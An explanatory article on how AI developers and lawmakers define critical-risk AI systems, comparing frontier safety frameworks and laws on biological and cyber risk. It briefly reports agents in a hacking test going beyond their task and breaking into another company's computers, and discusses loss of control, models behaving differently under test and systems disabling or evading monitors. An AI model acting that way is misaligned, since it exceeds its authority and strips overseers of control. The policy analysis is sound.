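# Critical-risk AI systems: biological weapons, infrastructure disruption and harm that cannot be contained

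## What is a critical-risk AI system?

A critical-risk AI system is one that could enable a catastrophic outcome that nobody can mitigate in the setting where people intend to use it. AI developers and lawmakers argue most about two cases: the spread of biological weapons, and the disruption of critical infrastructure, the services a society depends on, such as electricity and water. In both cases, they fear widespread harm that no one could stop once it had begun. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on OECD records of AI incidents up to August 2026, finds that fraud, fabricated information and cyberattacks are common among real incidents, while misuse in biology has so far not shown up in the same way.

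The phrase "critical-risk AI system" comes from press coverage of Meta, which owns Facebook and makes the Llama AI models. Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* on 3 February 2025, in line with safety commitments it had signed in May 2024. The framework uses the term "critical risk threshold" for a level that models can reach, and journalists then applied "critical risk" to a type of AI system. After TechCrunch spotted the document, Tom's Guide covered it for a general audience in *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*, and CDO Magazine hyphenated the term in its coverage, *Meta Unveils AI Framework, Sets Boundaries on Release of High-Risk AI Systems* (2025).

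### Meta's three levels

Meta started by listing six outcomes it wanted to prevent, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each, it wrote threat scenarios describing how a certain kind of actor might bring the outcome about with a model's help. The cyber outcomes were an automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network, the automated discovery and use of critical zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them), and widespread economic damage through fraud. The chemical and biological outcomes ranged from people with little skill gaining known weapons of medium impact to experts gaining new, high-impact biological weapons. None of the six outcomes mentions a power grid or a waterworks, so the argument about infrastructure relies on other documents and on what the first two cyber outcomes might make possible.

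A model's level depended on how much closer it would bring someone to carrying out one of these scenarios. The measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other tools they already have.

| Level | Where the model stands | What Meta undertook to do | Access in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift towards any threat scenario | Release | Depends on the release plan |
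| High | Significant uplift, but not enough to carry out a scenario | Do not release; add safeguards until the risk is moderate | A core research team |
| Critical | Would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario, with no way to mitigate the risk in the planned use | Stop development | A small number of experts |

"Uniquely enable" is a demanding standard because Meta defined it to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. Read literally, this means that if two companies had equally capable models, neither model would count as critical, because the scenario could still occur with the other one.

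Meta's classification also depended on the release plan. A model was critical only if Meta could not mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", so the same model might be critical as a free download but not as a monitored online service. A company that wanted to avoid a stop could therefore choose a more limited release.

A stop was not necessarily final. Each threat scenario covered one essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so other barriers might remain even if a model could carry out the scenario. Meta committed to pausing development to look for such barriers and, if it found any, adding them to the framework as new scenarios and testing again. The model could then drop to the high level. If Meta found none, development would stay frozen until adequate safeguards were in place. This approach is reasonable, but it lets the company that built the model decide whether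 a barrier remains and change its own threshold after seeing the test result. Meta also set no numerical threshold. It wrote that the science of evaluation could not yet measure uplift definitively, and left the final decision to expert discussion and senior managers.

Meta's April 2026 revision, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, uses a wider main standard, whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario, and replaces "stop" with "develop with mitigations".

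### Which harms count

Meta's framework included an outcome only if it met four criteria. The outcome had to be plausible, meaning Meta could trace a causal pathway and define at least one scenario along it that testers could simulate. It had to be catastrophic, with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects. It had to be net new, meaning it could not already be brought about at that scale, by those actors or for that cost. Finally, it had to be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning people would feel the damage at once or it would become inevitable because no feasible remedy existed.

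A criminal might use a chatbot to write scam messages that cost a pensioner her savings. This harm is plausible, since it already happens, but it is not catastrophic in Meta's sense. It is also not net new, because criminals ran the same scam before chatbots existed. Much of the damage can be repaired, since a bank can freeze an account or refund a customer, and the police have time to respond because losses mount case by case.

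Suppose a small group starts a pandemic by releasing a pathogen it could not have made without an AI model. Meta's biological scenarios describe the pathway. As for scale, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the equivalent policy at the company that makes ChatGPT, states that a new agent with high mortality and easy transmission could cause millions of deaths, "with few available societal safeguards". The harm is irremediable because withdrawing the model the next morning would not stop the infections already under way. It is "net new" only because the example assumes the group needed the model. Whether real models give such a group something it could not get elsewhere is the central factual dispute in the biological case.

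An outcome meets the last test if its harm is either immediate or impossible to contain. A pandemic takes time to spread, but it qualifies because nobody can contain it. A city-wide blackout qualifies because it affects everyone at once, even though engineers can usually restore the power. Both may count as critical, but the blackout is impossible to contain only if something prevents the repair.

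Meta did not apply its tests quite as strictly as it worded them. Its third cyber outcome, widespread economic damage through scams, is the pensioner's case repeated across many victims. Scale might make it catastrophic and cheap automation might make it net new, but the losses would still build up gradually and some of the money could be recovered.

OpenAI adopted much of the list in April 2025, crediting Meta in a footnote, and added a requirement that the capability be measurable. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a category, saying the risk did not fit its criteria. The AI commentator thezvi was unconvinced, granting in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society at large must supply part of the answer to AI persuasion, but pointing to the critical level in OpenAI's earlier version, at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act. The objection has some force, because criteria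 like these select harms that are sudden or irreversible and that a laboratory can simulate, and a slow harm could do more damage in the end. Meta acknowledged the limit in 2026, writing that harms which unfold gradually, or which people can partly repair, remain serious and are the responsibility of other parts of the company.

### Models, systems and uplift

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI model as the program that turns inputs into outputs, and an AI system as one or more models combined with other parts, such as a chat window or a content filter. The two terms mean the same thing in everyday talk, but the difference matters here because many safeguards are part of the system and not the model. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, including refusals, monitoring, restricted access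 and protection of the model against theft.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. A system built on such a model is an agent if it can pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings with little human oversight. An agent can carry out tasks that a chatbot could only advise on.

A thief would want the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Outside researchers gain a great deal from this, and Meta has long argued that openness lets the wider community check its work. But Bengio and colleagues note that once the weights are out, the risks spread irreversibly across borders, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

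The size of a model's uplift depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 people in 100 complete a task with a search engine, 5 in 100 with an open-weight model already in circulation, and 6 in 100 with a new model. An uplift study compares people who have the new model with a control group who do not. If the control group has only the search engine, the uplift is four points. If it can also use the older model, the uplift is one point. Meta's 2025 definition gave the control group "existing AI models", while OpenAI used the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. The choice matters a good deal over several years, because if the baseline moves to include each new model, a series of models that each add one point never shows a large uplift, even if people end up far more capable than they were before the first one.

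Two further terms apply this comparison to risk. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what existing tools and other available models already make possible. Residual risk is what remains after safeguards are in place. In the same invented example, suppose that safeguards turn away nine in ten of the people who want the new model's help, and that those people use the older open-weight model instead. The success rate is then 5.1 in 100. The developer has cut its own contribution to a tenth of a percentage point, but the success rate that the open-weight model made possible has not changed.

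### Two meanings of "uncontrollable"

Sometimes "uncontrollable" describes the harm, as when someone releases a pathogen and nobody can stop it from spreading. The AI model that helped them may have followed every instruction, and its operators may still be able to switch it off, but doing so would not stop the spread.

At other times the word describes the AI system, which is usually called loss of control. In its 2026 revision, Meta uses the term only for cases where people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off an AI system capable of serious effects in the real world, and have no feasible way to regain that power. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines it more loosely, as risks from "the inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It doesn't require the loss to be permanent, so a lapse of a few hours could qualify. The *International AI Safety Report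 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), like Meta, requires that there be no clear way to regain control. It also includes a passive form, in which no system escapes but people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer exercise real control.

An AI system can contribute to irreparable harm, such as a pandemic, while following its instructions. It can also go outside its instructions without causing such harm. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skill went beyond their task and broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, but OpenAI could still intervene. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused some of its training for two weeks while it isolated and hardened its machines.

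The biological case is mostly about uncontrollable harm. The infrastructure case also involves loss of control, because an agent with enough hacking ability could attack a network with or without a user's orders, and OpenAI now plans its safeguards against both. Open weights blur the distinction between uncontrollable harm and loss of control, because once thousands of people hold copies of a model, no one can shut them all down, even if the model has never disobeyed anyone.

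### Capability and risk

A critical capability is something a model can do when it has the right tools and no restrictions. A critical risk is a judgement about how likely severe harm is once the model is in use, given its safeguards and any limits the developer has set on access. People often confuse the two, partly because developers have called both "critical".

OpenAI classes a model as Critical based on its capability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is the company's first model at that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI released it after judging that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough. Meta's 2025 definition depended on safeguards as well as capability, so the same model would not have counted as critical if Meta shared OpenAI's confidence in the safeguards.

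The two judgements rest on different kinds of evidence. Testers can measure a capability fairly directly, by switching off the safeguards and giving the model hard tasks. Even so, OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better tools may draw more out of it later. OpenAI has also rated models as past a threshold only because it could not rule this out, so a high rating may reflect caution as much as proven ability.

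To call the remaining risk low, a developer must estimate how many people will try to misuse the model, how well refusals and monitoring will stop them, and whether the weights will stay secret. Theft of the weights could remove most of the safeguards overnight without making the model any less capable. The Singapore Consensus gives reason to be wary of optimistic estimates. It reports that models now surpass PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse, and that they are released with safeguards people can consistently get round.

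Since April 2026, Meta has committed to evaluating its models both before and after applying safeguards, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). This makes it possible to see how much of a low risk rating comes from the model's own limits and how much from its safeguards. A low rating that depends on safeguards is less reassuring for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can remove most of them. A developer that publishes the weights of a highly capable model therefore has to rely mainly on the limits of the people who might misuse it.

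## Where do developers and laws draw the line?

A developer that rates its models by capability has to write down beforehand which capabilities count. OpenAI does this in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, which sets two thresholds for each area the company tracks. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger. It reaches Critical if it opens a new route to severe harm "with no ready precedent". OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In May 2026, the company said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

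### OpenAI's High and Critical

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of producing a threat without human involvement |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human involvement, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone |
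| What OpenAI undertook to do | Put safeguards in place before release, and protect the weights | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI's High threshold for biology covers models that could help novices, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, create threats that already exist. Its Critical threshold covers models that could help experts create new threats as dangerous as the agents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention puts in its top class. A model useful only to experts could therefore, in principle, reach Critical without reaching High. OpenAI tests mainly for biology and uses the results as a guide to chemistry too, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

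Neither cyber threshold mentions power stations, but OpenAI refers to infrastructure when explaining its Critical level. It warns that a model able to break into all software could let a single actor cause a catastrophe by "hacking military or industrial systems". The threshold itself describes a skill, so a model with that skill would be Critical even if nobody ever used it to attack anything important.

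*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, calls the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also objects to the word "automating", since a model might make human hackers frighteningly more effective well before it could replace them. This objection seems right to me, because the framework has no clear place for a model that only makes a skilled team ten times faster. Yet less than sixteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

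OpenAI keeps a second set of definitions for regulators. Its Frontier Governance Framework sorts models into three tiers, and in biology and cybersecurity the upper two repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. The document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. That dollar figure is at least two hundred times lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, yet the capability definitions barely differ. The harm figure may help OpenAI decide which subjects to worry about, but it seems to have little to do with where OpenAI draws the line within a subject.

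### What Meta changed in 2026

Meta starts from outcomes when deciding where to draw the line. In April 2026, it changed both its test for a critical model and what happens to a model that meets it.

Meta's 2025 rules classed a model as critical if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta committed to stop developing any such model. Meta now has two tests for the critical level. A model is critical if continued development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which covers dangers that arise while Meta is still training the model or building tools around it. It is also critical if releasing it could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned use. This second test keeps the 2025 wording but also covers new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta cannot estimate. A model that meets neither test is rated high if its release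 could substantially contribute to a scenario.

| Change | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|
| "Substantially contribute" becomes the test for danger during development, and for the high level | Tighter |
| "Stop development" becomes "develop with mitigations" | Looser |
| Access for a small number of experts becomes "heightened access controls" | Looser |
| Loss of control joins the cyber, chemical and biological risks | Tighter |
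| The first cyber outcome covers targets with typical security, where it used to require a well-defended one | Tighter |
| Cyber scenarios compare attackers with what they could do without frontier AI, where uplift used to mean an advantage over existing AI models | Tighter |

The first change narrows the 2025 loophole for equally capable models from different companies, since both can now at least count as high. The last change lets small improvements add up, because the baseline no longer moves with each new model.

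Meta also added "large-scale casualties" to its cyber outcomes, which previously covered break-ins, software flaws and economic damage. An attack that killed people by cutting off their electricity would fit the new wording much more easily, though Meta still does not name infrastructure as a target.

Meta gave up less than it might seem by dropping the word "stop", because it may continue developing a critical-risk model only if the catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" and it has validated safeguards that reduce the model's risk to moderate. Meta also acknowledges that a critical model needs access limits too strict for active development, so some kind of pause would probably follow anyway. But Meta does not define "acceptable", and the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk both assign the rating and run the process that decides what happens next. In 2025 Meta's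 default was to stop and look for a reason to resume, but it is now to continue under conditions, which a company under commercial pressure will find easier to accept.

The new table is also inconsistent. Meta describes its levels as the risk before any safeguards, which is a stricter and clearer basis than the 2025 one. But one of the two routes to critical still depends on whether Meta can mitigate the risk, which nobody can judge without considering safeguards.

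For loss of control, Meta lists two failures of oversight rather than specific disasters: losing the ability to judge whether a system is safe before release, and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. The first could happen because AI development outpaces testing, or because a model performs differently in tests and in use. The second could happen because a system disables its monitors or learns to avoid them. Meta argues that many paths to catastrophe involve these failures, while the catastrophes themselves may be impossible to foresee, and it assumes that serious harm would eventually follow. This is a sensible way to make a vague fear measurable, but it fits poorly with Meta's rule that each risk must have an identifiable pathway to a catastrophic outcome, because Meta only assumes the last part of the pathway.

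### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

Many other developers have written similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve of these policies and lists capability thresholds among their shared elements. The thresholds themselves differ between policies.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, updated its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to version 3.4 in July. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. This is close to OpenAI's High threshold, except that OpenAI's wording covers only creating the threat, not using it.

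The upper threshold concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists in the world. A model crosses the threshold if it could take that specialist's place. Anthropic's baseline is therefore fixed in time, like OpenAI's, which is set at 2021. Anthropic (2026) had rewritten this threshold only that May, to better match the threat it was worried about.

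The policy's other two thresholds cover misaligned systems (those that might work against their operators) in high-stakes settings and AI that automates research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. This is odd, because a month before version 3.4, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed that governments require developers to test for four catastrophic risks, including offensive cyber operations.

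Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do at a threshold. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

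I find the reasoning plausible for any one company, but I worry that every developer can make the same argument about the others. If they all do, none of them will pause.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, defines a "Critical Capability Level" as the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In biology, this level concerns people with low to medium resources, which makes it closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. The April 2026 version added a lower "Tracked" level for significant but not severe harm, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but not cyber. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the two levels separately.

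Google DeepMind puts no figure on "severe". Its wording is also hard to apply, because a model reaches the level if its help results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", and expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, which adds one expected death a year. The model may reach the level if "severe scale" refers to the attack, but it is far below it if the phrase refers to the added expected harm.

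When a model reaches one of these levels, Google DeepMind requires safeguards and a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing it outside the company. For misuse risks, the company can continue developing the model without first judging that the remaining risk is acceptable. It may also take into account whether somebody else already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a marginal-risk argument that could justify quite a lot. In explaining how closely to guard model weights, the company distinguishes biological and chemical threats, some of which are difficult to defend against, from cyberattacks, which automated defence and social adaptation may blunt.

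The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for risks the laboratory considers intolerable. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a red line, the framework calls for suspending release, development or both, which is closer to Meta's 2025 rule than to Meta's present one. The laboratory considers the setting, the likely attacker and the model's capability together, so a dangerous capability alone does not put a model past a red line.

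### What the law counts as catastrophic

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

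- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, where the model acts without meaningful human oversight
- the model evading the control of its developer or user

The figure of 50 people includes the seriously injured, but OpenAI mentions only deaths when it restates the figure in its compliance document. Anthropic doesn't use the legal definition in its own policy, where "catastrophic risk" means something much larger, such as a threat to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The meaning of the phrase therefore depends on which document it comes from. Crossing California's threshold does not make a model illegal. The law mainly requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce these risks, follow what they have published, and report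 serious incidents.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a higher casualty threshold than California's law, at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, and the same damage threshold of $1 billion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The figure of 100 comes from the text as first passed, but people still quote it as the final rule.

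The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which covers large-scale effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, without specifying a number of deaths. The voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The cyber category covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical systems.

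The Act mentions critical infrastructure more directly in its definition of a serious incident, which includes "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". A blackout may not count as irreversible if engineers restore power after a week, however many homes it affected. It could still be a serious incident under another part of the definition if it caused even one death. The Act also lists AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in electricity, gas, heating and water supply. That rule covers AI that helps run infrastructure, but does little about a general-purpose model that helps someone attack it.

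Lawmakers also have to decide which developers these duties apply to, and they mostly do so by the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, while California's law applies above 10^26. Anthropic's proposal combines the lower figure with a test of the company's AI revenue or research spending. Anthropic admits that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case a threshold based on capability might make more sense. Computation appeals to lawmakers because it is easy to count before a model exists, but it is a rather weak guide to what the model can do.

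### One blackout under three definitions

Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to break into the company that supplies a large city with electricity. The company's security is typical for its industry. The model finds software flaws that nobody knew about, and the gang decides at every stage how to use them. The power is off for nine days, 80 people die, and property damage comes to $3 billion. Engineers then restore the supply.

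The 80 deaths and $3 billion fall far short of OpenAI's standard for severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The model might still rate as High because it automated the discovery and use of important flaws. One success against a typical company would not show that the model was Critical.

Meta's 2026 definition covers the blackout and would rate the model at least high, provided that the model made the attack significantly cheaper or faster than it would have been without frontier AI. The target had typical security and the financial loss was significant, although Meta does not say how large a loss must be to count as significant.

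California's definition excludes the blackout unless the model also evaded somebody's control. The blackout exceeds both of the law's thresholds, but the gang directed the attack, so the model did not act without meaningful human oversight.

If the gang instead gave the model only a goal and the model did everything else, the same 80 deaths would fall under California's definition. OpenAI might rate the model Critical if the target was well enough defended and the method was new, even though the harm would still be far below OpenAI's own threshold for severe harm. Meta's answer would stay the same.

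The Californian law treats biological weapons differently. If the gang had used the model's expert-level help to make one, it would not matter who was in charge. Legislators apparently considered advice dangerous enough in biology, but in hacking they were concerned with models that act alone. This leaves a gap where a model makes a team of human attackers much stronger, the same gap described in the critique of OpenAI's High threshold.

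### Thresholds on outcomes or on capabilities

Meta argues for starting from outcomes because the disasters a society wants to prevent change slowly. The abilities of AI models change every few months, so a list of dangerous abilities may soon be out of date. An outcome can also be reached in several ways, so if a model turns out to help in a way nobody had thought of, the developer can add a scenario without rewriting the policy's purpose.

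Thresholds based on outcomes may last longer than those based on capabilities, but the evidence so far is thin. Anthropic revised its capability threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". But Meta, which uses outcomes, also reworded its cyber outcomes and added a new area of risk within fourteen months.

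The case for capability thresholds is that developers can test them before release, when the results are still useful. A laboratory can give a model a difficult task and record the result, but it can't directly test whether the model would cause a pandemic. OpenAI will track a risk only if it can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm. Publishing a threshold also lets outsiders check models against it. If OpenAI says that a Critical model can exploit many well-defended systems without help, an independent tester can try to find out whether a particular model does that.

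Applying a threshold based on outcomes also requires making judgements about attackers, defences and luck. Meta acknowledges that it cannot anticipate every scenario and that experts differ considerably over how and how soon AI capabilities will develop. It withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios for understandable security reasons, but this makes it hard for outsiders to dispute a rating.

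In practice the two approaches overlap a good deal. Meta derives a set of "enabling capabilities" from each scenario and tests for those. OpenAI derives its capability thresholds from threat models that end in severe harm. Both companies have to judge whether a skill could lead to a disaster. OpenAI does most of this when it writes the threshold, and Meta does more of it when it rates the model. I prefer OpenAI's approach for any decision that might cost the company money, because a published threshold is harder to adjust after an inconvenient result. But a capability threshold can miss the danger altogether if the company chose the wrong skill, so someone has to keep comparing the threshold with the harms it is meant to represent.

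Anthropic has moved towards a third approach. It still names capabilities, but says it cannot specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. This approach handles surprises better than a fixed list does, but a lenient judge can let a weak argument pass. Anthropic also accepts that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good assessment, so it would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

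## Why might the harm be impossible to contain?

Meta's word "irremediable" and the European Union's phrase "serious and irreversible disruption" both assume that some harms continue after people have noticed them and begun to respond. Five premises usually support this assumption:

1. Some harms spread by themselves.
2. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public.
3. Attacks can outrun repair.
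4. Linked systems fail together.
5. The more people are able to cause a catastrophe, the likelier it is that one of them will.

An argument about a pandemic doesn't depend on systems being linked, and an argument about a blackout doesn't depend on the harm spreading by itself. Both arguments fail if the damage can be repaired quickly enough. The premises about weights and capable people mainly concern how likely an attack is and why stopping one attacker would not end the danger.

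### Harm that spreads by itself

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak that starts with one case produces, on average, R^n new cases in its nth generation. If R is 2, the tenth generation has 2^10 new cases, or about 1,000. If R is 0.8, it has 0.8^10, or about 0.1, so the outbreak has most likely died out by then, after about five cases in all.

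The premise therefore holds only if R stays above 1. R depends on the pathogen, but also on how often people meet and how many of them are immune. If vaccines and isolation together block 60% of infections, an R of 2 falls to 0.8. If that happens after the fifth generation, which has 32 new cases, about 130 more people fall ill before the outbreak ends, compared with about 4,100 if it happens after the tenth.

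In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue that a single biological attack could reach the whole world before anyone mounted an effective defence. They point out that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. Lockdowns caused a global recession but did not prevent millions of deaths.

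Health authorities stopped SARS in 2003 after about 8,000 known cases, without a vaccine, mainly by finding and isolating the sick. Regulators authorised COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's genome being published, and Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* (2022) that the vaccines prevented about 14 million COVID-19 deaths in their first year of use. But countries had reported nearly two million deaths by the end of 2020. A pandemic that can be contained in principle may still do what most people would consider catastrophic damage before anyone contains it.

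Some malicious software also copies itself from machine to machine. The owner of an infected computer is better off than an infected patient, because the owner can disconnect the computer, wipe it and restore its contents from a backup. A patch protects a computer as soon as someone installs it, and a software company can send it to millions of customers in a day.

### Weights that nobody can recall

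Taken literally, this premise requires only that one person keep a copy of the model. That would make the opportunity for misuse permanent, but not necessarily the harm. The argument also assumes that the model is capable enough to help cause a catastrophe, that its safeguards can be removed, and that defences won't improve enough in the meantime to prevent one.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the least cautious group may decide for everyone. If ten research teams have similar models and nine think publishing the weights is too dangerous, the tenth can publish anyway, perhaps hoping to speed up medical research.

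*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that giving defenders better models may not always make older ones harmless. Even a very capable model for predicting protein structures may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to develop. Progress in a field may also approach a ceiling, which would let latecomers catch up with defenders. Defenders have better prospects with software, because a newer model can look for the same flaws that an older one would find, and the software's owner can then fix them.

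### Attacks that outrun repair

For the harm to be impossible to contain, it has to grow faster than people can detect the attack, develop a remedy and deliver it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have the advantage in both biology and critical infrastructure. Cures take a long time to develop, and many viruses still have none. Defenders of infrastructure have to address every weakness, because an attacker needs only one that they overlooked.

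The infrastructure half of this argument is weaker than it sounds. One overlooked vulnerability may let an attacker into a network, but how much damage follows and how long it lasts depend on what else is connected and whether the owner has backups.

*Misuse Risks*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, repeats an estimate that developing a vaccine could cost ten thousand times as much as developing a new virus. Governments can spend vastly more than a terrorist group, as they did during COVID-19, so the months that a vaccine takes are a bigger problem than its price. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and warns that AI research meant for defence could increase that advantage.

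*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a reason to think the harm could be contained. In its model, small organisations lag behind the scientific frontier, so faster science widens the gap between their weapons and the defences that large organisations can build. If small organisations are 20 years behind, and science and its defensive uses advance together, the frontier is 1.8 times as advanced as what small organisations have when capabilities grow by 3% a year, and 2.7 times as advanced when they grow by 5%.

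The same model shows why AI might be a problem. If AI gives small organisations half the capabilities they lacked, the ratio at 3% growth falls from 1.8 to 1.3. Faster science still helps, but growth would have to reach about 12% a year to restore the original ratio. The model also ignores the delay before a capability can be used. A vaccine design protects nobody until factories have made the vaccine and people have taken it.

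*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether cyberattacks have a single offense-defense balance to measure. The term can refer to how much damage attacks do, how difficult they are or how well they work as coercion, and one technology might shift these in different directions. A model that finds software flaws easily could make successful break-ins more common but shorter on average, if defenders also use it to find intruders. It seems more useful to ask how long a particular kind of victim would need to recover than to measure an overall balance.

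### Systems that fail together

Modern services rely on one another, so a failure in one may stop several more. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* gives a formula for the chance that a system fails when it needs every one of its parts. If each of N parts fails independently with probability F, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − F)^N. With 20 parts and a 1% chance of failure for each, the system's chance of failure is about 18%.

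If every part has an equally reliable backup that fails independently, the system's chance of failure drops to 0.2%. But a backup does not help much if it runs the same software as the part it replaces, because one flaw can then disable both. The harm would be impossible to contain only if the parts were linked in ways that let a failure spread or exposed many of them to the same cause, and the people in charge had no workable substitute, such as running the equipment by hand.

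Three past events give some idea of how containment works in practice.

| Event | Scale | Estimated cost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, August 2003 | An area with about 50 million people | $4–10 billion in the United States | Up to 4 days; more than a week of rolling blackouts in parts of Ontario |
| NotPetya malware, June 2017 | Organisations in more than 60 countries | More than $10 billion | About 10 days to rebuild one large company's network |
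| Faulty CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | More than $5 billion | 78 minutes to withdraw the update; about 6 days to bring back 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows software |

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to Ohio, where a utility's computers were failing and its power lines touched trees it had not trimmed. After another important line shut down, the blackout spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario in seven minutes. More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants went offline. The task force concluded that such a cascade "cannot be stopped by human intervention once started".

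The cascade did stop, however, because the disturbance weakened with distance and denser, higher-voltage networks absorbed it. Some areas separated from the failing grid and kept enough generation to meet their own demand, helped by equipment that automatically cut off some customers. The task force also found that protective devices had greatly accelerated the spread because they responded to heavy loads as if they were faults. Without them, operators might have had between 15 minutes and an hour to act. The speed of a cascade therefore depends partly on the system's design, which engineers can change.

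Some of the harm from the blackout was permanent, even though the power came back. Anderson and Bell (2012) attributed about 90 additional deaths in New York City to the blackout, which would exceed the casualty figure in California's law.

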